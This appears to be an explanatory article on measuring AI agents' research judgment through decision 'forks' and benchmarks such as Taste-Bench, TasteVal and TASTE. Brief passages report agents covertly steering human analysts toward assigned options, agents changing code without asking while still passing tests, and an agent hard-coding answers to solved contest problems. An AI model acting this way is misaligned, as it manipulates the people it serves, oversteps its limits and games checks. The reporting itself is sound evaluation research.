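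For each analyst and decision, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's favored option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The designers also made the choices affect the result. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and each analytical choice moved the estimate by several points. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue from the coin flips on the four analytical decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

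Sampling alone might have missed all five decisions. In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. At that rate, ten sampled runs would all make those choices 39% of the time, and an evaluator could conclude that the task contained no forks. But Miao and colleagues point to benchmarks where agents' analytical choices on a fixed dataset varied substantially between runs.

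Because both options are defensible, the trial can show which one people or agents tend to choose, but not whether they chose well. A test of judgment needs one option to be better for reasons the agent could discover. For example, an evaluator could put copies of some training records into the test set and count how many runs check for duplicates before relying on the test score. A run that never checks is then counted as wrong, even though its log contains no decision about checking.

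*the tests passed the patch still guessed*, a LessWrong post, describes a small software version of this idea. The task deliberately left open whether something should be local or shared, and the correct response was to ask and then stop. Five of nine runs did so. The other four changed the code without asking but passed every test, so the test results alone would not have revealed the omission. When the task stated the boundary, all 12 runs followed it.

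Small changes in the instructions can therefore remove the decision. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found a weaker effect of this kind in data analysis. Agents analyzed the same evidence of harm, presented as being about either alcohol or a vaccine. With GLM-5.2, the gap between the conclusions about alcohol and those about the vaccine fell from 88 percentage points to 72 and then 54 as the task made the intended analysis clearer. An evaluator who builds in a decision should try several wordings before treating the share of agents that miss it as a measure of judgment.

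Building such tasks takes much more work than searching existing logs, and the results may not carry over to other research. The Anthropic trial used one task with synthetic data. A built-in decision also tests only omissions the designers thought of, so it can't replace freezing real runs on a schedule.

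## How does the choice of fork points change what is measured?

A score on a set of forks depends on the agent, but also on how the evaluator chose the forks. Suppose an agent meets easy and hard forks equally often. It takes the better option at 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Now the evaluator keeps only some of the forks and asks the same agent again:

| Forks the evaluator keeps | Share that are hard | Agent's score |
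|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 60% |
| Those where two attempts chose differently, as in parallel forks | 70% | 48% |
| Those where the agent chose badly, as in detour forks | 87.5% | 37.5% |

The agent is equally good in every row, but its score falls because the forks where it goes wrong are mostly hard ones. The choice of forks also affects which kinds of judgment a test covers.

### Five parts of research judgment

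An agent that has to make a small language model better at answering questions about long documents must choose a question to investigate, such as whether the model fails because its training texts were short. It then designs an experiment, perhaps training on longer texts while keeping the total amount of text the same. If the score rises by two points, the agent has to decide whether two identical runs could differ by that much. If the gain disappears on another dataset, it may look instead at how the model keeps track of word positions. It also has to decide when to stop.

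These parts overlap, since an agent that misreads its results will probably stop at the wrong time. But each locating method finds some of them more easily than others:

| Locating method | Favors | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans | Designing experiments (inference) | Reading results (evidence: 29 of 40 plans for one data analysis had no rule for reaching a verdict); stopping (inference) |
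| High entropy | Choices the agent wavers over, in any part (evidence from a household simulator) | Confident habits in reading results, changing course and stopping (inference) |
| Sampled continuations | Early choices of approach, and reading the final results (evidence from programming contests and simulated diagnosis) | Small differences between good designs; changing course when no single step matters much (inference from arithmetic) |
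| Comparing a success with a failure | Designing experiments toward a set goal (evidence: Taste-Bench's tasks) | Choosing questions (evidence: the tasks supply them); mistakes that every attempt shares (inference) |
| Detours inside one run | Approaches that fail visibly while the agent can still recover (evidence: the selection rules) | Dead ends the agent never left; stopping too early (inference) |
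| Freezing on a schedule | Changing course and stopping (inference) | Short-lived choices between two freezes (inference) |

Much of the table is inferred because the studies behind it didn't sort their forks by which part of judgment they test. Pan and colleagues, for example, divide Taste-Bench by subject and by how they found each fork. Someone could check the table by taking a few hundred forks from each method and labeling which part of judgment each one tests.

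Forks test the choice of research questions less than any other part of the work. A person usually sets the goal before the run begins, so a fork inside the run can test the choice of a smaller question but not whether the project was worth starting.

### Taste-Bench's easiest and hardest forks

Taste-Bench gives the best evidence on how much the choice of forks matters, because the same 14 models answered all 502 questions. Pan and colleagues put each question to a model twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and count it as correct only if the model is right both times. An uninformed model's score therefore depends on how it chooses. It would score 25% if it guessed afresh each time, 0% if it always picked the first option, and about 50% if it picked the same option in both orders for reasons unrelated to which did better.

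| Forks | Questions | Tasks | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, engineering | 124 | 62 | 58.1% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| Parallel, research | 48 | 8 | 50.9% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Detour, research | 64 | 22 | 50.8% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Detour, engineering | 266 | 133 | 35.9% | 48.1% | 35.3% |

The means are slightly low because unreadable answers count as wrong, and Grok 4.20 Reasoning gave 459 of them in 1,004 tries.

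Pan and colleagues write that detour forks are harder in both subjects, but the gap is 22 points in engineering and a negligible 0.1 in research. The selection effect in the opening example might explain the difference. The engineering runs came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which are close in age to the tested models, so the tested models may tend to choose the same bad options. The research runs came from older models, whose mistakes newer models may no longer make. This is a guess, and the two subjects also differ in other ways.

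In one of the engineering detours, an agent had to add a placeholder to the documentation tool of Ansible, a program for managing servers. It could insert the placeholder where the tool assembles its output, or change what two helper functions return. The agent changed the helpers, and three tests failed because they called those functions directly and expected the old output. A fork like this can measure caution about changing code that other code relies on, which is useful in research software but has little to do with choosing an experiment or interpreting a result.

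### How far ahead the evidence lies

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate each fork's time horizon, according to what would settle the choice:

| What justifies the better option | Questions | Mean of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact in the prefix | 158 | 62.3% |
| Several hints in the prefix | 219 | 42.9% |
| The next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| More work | 69 | 21.0% |

The original scale had five scores. Only 13 of the 502 questions got the score for forks that take longest to settle, which need substantial further work, so Pan and colleagues merged them with 56 that need a quick local check. The benchmark therefore contains almost no choices whose value becomes clear only after weeks of experiments.

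The strongest models probably weren't guessing, despite a score of 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15 of the 69 more-work questions right. Across all questions, it changed its answer with the order of the options only 11% of the time. If it did so equally often here, it picked the worse option in both orders on about two thirds of these forks, which suggests a firm preference for those options.

A low score on detour forks could reflect bad judgment, but it could also come from how the forks were selected, since a detour fork exists only because an agent found the worse option attractive. Some labels may also be wrong. If nothing in the prefix favors the winning option, that option may have won by luck, and a model that chose sensibly would lose the point.

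GPT-5.5 had the correct answer when it rated each fork's horizon, which may have made some hints look stronger than they were. If it couldn't work out why an answer was right, it would probably have assigned a long horizon. The more-work level may therefore consist partly of forks that are hard for language models to judge, which would make the low scores there less surprising.

The horizon also doesn't account for all of the difference in difficulty. If it did, the mean on parallel research forks would be about 37%, because 21 of the 48 need more work, but the actual mean is 51%. The same calculation gives 44% for detour engineering forks, but their mean is 36%.

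### Three weightings and three leaders

Models have different strengths, so the mix of forks can change which model scores higher. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on parallel research forks, 31 correct answers to 27, but lost on detour engineering forks, 94 to 128.

There is good evidence that Sol is better on detour engineering forks, but only weak evidence that Opus 5 is better on parallel research forks. Even if Opus 5 got every parallel research fork right that Sol did and four more, two equally good models would produce such a result one time in eight. Chance would produce a gap as large as the 34 in engineering only about 2% of the time, even if the models had no correct answers in common, which is the case where luck produces the largest gaps.

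Grok 4.5 leads on the forks that need more work, with 25 of 69 correct. The next best models got 18. But if all 14 models had guessed independently, with a 25% chance of being right on each question, the top score would have been at least 25 about 30% of the time.

Reweighting the horizon levels shows how much depends on the mix. The percentages in the first column are the weights for decisive facts, hints, the next observation and more work:

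| Weights | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31/44/11/14, as in the benchmark | 44.7% | **58.2%** | 57.4% | 53.2% |
| 25/25/25/25 | 39.4% | 50.9% | **51.1%** | 47.3% |
| 10/20/20/50 | 31.6% | 39.3% | 40.2% | **42.0%** |

Each model's answers are the same in every row, and only the weighting of the forks changes. The mean score is 13 points lower when long-horizon forks get half the weight than it is with the benchmark's own mix, and each weighting has a different leader. These leads are fragile. In the bottom row, 69 questions determine half the score, and Grok 4.5 would have lost its lead over GPT-5.5 if it had missed three more of them.

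Pan and colleagues' headline score is also weighted. It gives the 112 research questions and the 390 engineering questions equal total weight, so each research question counts about three and a half times as much as an engineering one. Opus 5 ranks third on that score but ties for fifth if every question counts the same.

The right weights depend on what the evaluator wants to know. Predicting how an agent will do in a real project requires knowing how often each kind of fork arises there, but Taste-Bench's mix mostly reflects which forks passed its filters. The published results also stop at GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may well score higher and rank in a different order.

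### Forks that sound obvious

Taste-Bench's wording filter drops a question if all four judge models can answer it from the options alone. This had a large effect on which questions survived. The judges were right 76% to 86% of the time on the 562 parallel engineering forks that Pan and colleagues proposed, but only 35% to 64% of the time on the 124 they released.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, because removing the questions that every judge gets right lowers every judge's score, whatever the reason they were right. Four judges who were each 82% accurate and made mistakes independently would fall to 67%. The actual average fell to 53% because the judges tended to be right about the same questions.

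The filter makes sense for testing whether a model can use the prefix, because it removes questions that can be answered without it. But it also removes some mistakes that agents actually make. In one discarded question, the task was to have GPT-3.5 write programs for a set of contest problems. The options were to hard-code answers to the three problems already solved and return nothing for the rest, or to keep a general method that handled every problem. Every judge preferred the general method. Yet both options describe something a recorded agent did, so an agent in the middle of its work did choose to hard-code the answers.

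An agent can therefore choose badly even when it knows the better option. Forks where this happens test whether the agent applies what it knows, but the filter removes them whenever all four judges identify the better option.

This also means a Taste-Bench score is not the share of decisions a model gets right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.8% on the released parallel engineering forks. If it had scored 90% on the 438 that Pan and colleagues proposed but did not release, its score on all 562 would have been 87%. The 90% is invented, and some of the 438 had unreliable labels, but a gap of that size is plausible.

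### Tests of other parts of research

Several other groups tried to measure research taste in 2026. Their conclusions seem to disagree, mostly because the models had to make different decisions in each study.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning tasks with set goals and did not freeze any runs. The tested model proposed experiments and read the reports, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implemented the experiments. Each run had 40 hours of computation on one GPU. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and their best attempt became the baseline.

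Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by its compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

That total combines designing experiments, reading results and changing course, so a model can do well overall and still be bad at one of them. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A fork placed just after a small improvement might have favored the humans, even though Fable 5.1's overall multiplier was 1.7.

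TasteVal provides little evidence about how agents decide when to stop, because each run lasts until it exhausts its computing or time budget. Jaffe and Sherburn state that it doesn't measure the choice of problems either. Its tasks come with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure that the drop is real, but it suggests that part of the models' advantage comes from having a clear number to improve.

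*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested an earlier point in the research. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, working both alone and as a team, and each time proposed five small experiments and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 proposals, including those ranked last. If it had run only the favorites, nobody could tell whether a rejected experiment would have been better.

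The agent's first choice was the experiment that three model auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment that the agent had written down first did about as well. The agent's ranking beat that rule by 3 points, with an interval from −8 to 15. So the agents proposed many worthwhile experiments, but Kanke could not show that they knew which ones to run. The auditors saw the results before judging the experiments, so outcome bias may affect their choices. There was also no human baseline.

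The next test, which involves no experiments, is *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). It compares models' choices between proposals for AI safety research with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

Baig and colleagues kept a pair in TASTE only if a researcher felt strongly about it after a discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, close to chance, so the 77% is the human level on unusually clear cases. Because TASTE keeps pairs that look clear to people, while Taste-Bench's wording filter removes forks that look easy to models, scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

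The difference in selection may also explain why extra reasoning helped in one test but not the other. Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% on TASTE when it reasoned at maximum effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Taste-Bench fell by 0.2 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Everything the researchers judged in TASTE was in the text, so a model can do better by reading it more carefully, whereas at many Taste-Bench forks the deciding evidence doesn't exist yet. But this can't be the full explanation, because only one of the five models, Fable 5, benefited from more reasoning in both of TASTE's formats.

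Two further studies separate the question from the method, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Human and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of published papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, judging separately which design was more convincing and which question would teach us more. According to a Chinese news summary, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design. On questions, only Fable 5.1 was clearly better than the published papers, and no OpenAI model won more than half.

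*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from pre-2026 literature and compared them with papers researchers published in 2026. The proposals often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper but rarely a concrete approach. On a combined measure, the proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched each other.

The models seem to be better at methods than questions in one study, and the reverse in the other. But Hall and Myers asked whether a design was convincing, while Zhong and colleagues asked whether researchers had done something similar, and a design can convince graders even if nobody has used it. The models also differed, since Hall and Myers tested the newest and strongest ones, while *IdeaTaste* included lighter ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Matching doesn't seem to simply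 penalize originality, because experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who wrote them rated the unmatched ones lowest.

The low scores on questions in Hall and Myers's test are also hard to interpret, because they found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. This disagreement pulls every score toward 50%, so even a model with excellent questions would have trouble scoring well.

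| Source | What the model decides | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiments to run on a set problem | Best expert attempt | Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as compute-efficient |
| Kanke | Which of its own experiments is most worth running | Model auditors who saw the results | 38% match, against 20% by chance |
| Baig and colleagues | Which of two proposals is better | Experienced researchers | 60%, against 77% for people |
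| Hall and Myers | What to study, and with what design | Graders comparing with published papers | Strong designs, mostly weaker questions |
| Zhong and colleagues | What to propose from earlier literature | Papers published the next year | 18% of the human level |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on Taste-Bench but was close to chance on TASTE. Opus 5 was also close to chance on TASTE, although its compute multiplier suggests that it is about as good as the experts at choosing experiments on a set problem. A model can do well on one test and poorly on another because judging whether a safety proposal matters is a different task from lowering an error rate in limited GPU hours.

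Even "good questions" can mean several things. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra proposed 42 non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper, while Fable 5.1 proposed seven. By that measure, the OpenAI model has much better taste in questions. But reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for experiments by Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 than for those by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. An experiment can be surprising without being worth pursuing, which may be why OpenAI's models did well on originality here and poorly on importance in Hall and Myers's test, though the subjects and some of the model versions also differed.

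### Choosing forks by a stated rule

An evaluator has to select forks, but can make the selection explicit by starting with a sampling frame, a list of every step that could have been chosen. For a research test, it might contain every step at which an agent launched an experiment, edited its analysis or stated a conclusion, in all runs by certain agents during a certain month. It should include failed and unfinished runs, and the evaluator should report what was left out. For example, Pan and colleagues left out research logs that were too long, but those logs are where one would expect the longest time horizons.

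The evaluator can then divide the list into groups (strata), such as the five parts of judgment or the early, middle and late thirds of a run. Drawing a fixed number of forks from each group prevents the most common kind from dominating the test. It also lets the evaluator report a separate score for each group, which is more useful than one average if different readers care about different groups.

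Random control points should come from the steps that the locating method did not flag. They show how many decisions the method misses. Suppose a set of runs contains 900 steps, of which a method flags 100. The evaluator tests half of the flagged steps and one in 20 of the others:

| | Steps | Tested | Weight | Real decisions among those tested | Agent chose well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 2 | 30 | 15 |
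| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 3 |

The weight is 1/(inclusion probability), so each tested step stands in for all the steps like it. Without weights, the agent chose well at 18 of 34 decisions, or 53%. With weights, its score is

(15 × 2 + 3 × 20) / (30 × 2 + 4 × 20) = 90 / 140 = 64%

The control points also suggest that about 80 of the 140 decisions were at steps the method never flagged. This estimate is useful even to readers who don't need the overall score.

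The weighted score is noisy because each unflagged decision counts 20 times. If the agent had chosen well at two of the four unflagged decisions instead of three, the score would have been 50%. An evaluator needs far more than 40 control points for a stable estimate, and most of them will turn out not to be decisions. Sampling more heavily from unflagged steps that launch experiments or interpret results would help, as long as the weights account for the heavier sampling.

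Weighting can't recover decisions that had no chance of being selected. Weighting each group of forks in Taste-Bench by how many Pan and colleagues originally proposed raises the mean score from 44.7% to 47.7%, but it only makes the surviving forks count more. Forks that all four judges found obvious still have no effect on the score, and neither do choices that no recorded agent faced or omissions that left no step to list.

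The evaluator could at least cover the obvious-sounding forks with little extra work. The wording filter removed 1,080 questions. If the evaluator kept a random 5% of them, about 54, and gave each a weight of 20, the test could estimate how models do on those forks. Their labels would need the same check as the others, and the main score could still leave them out.
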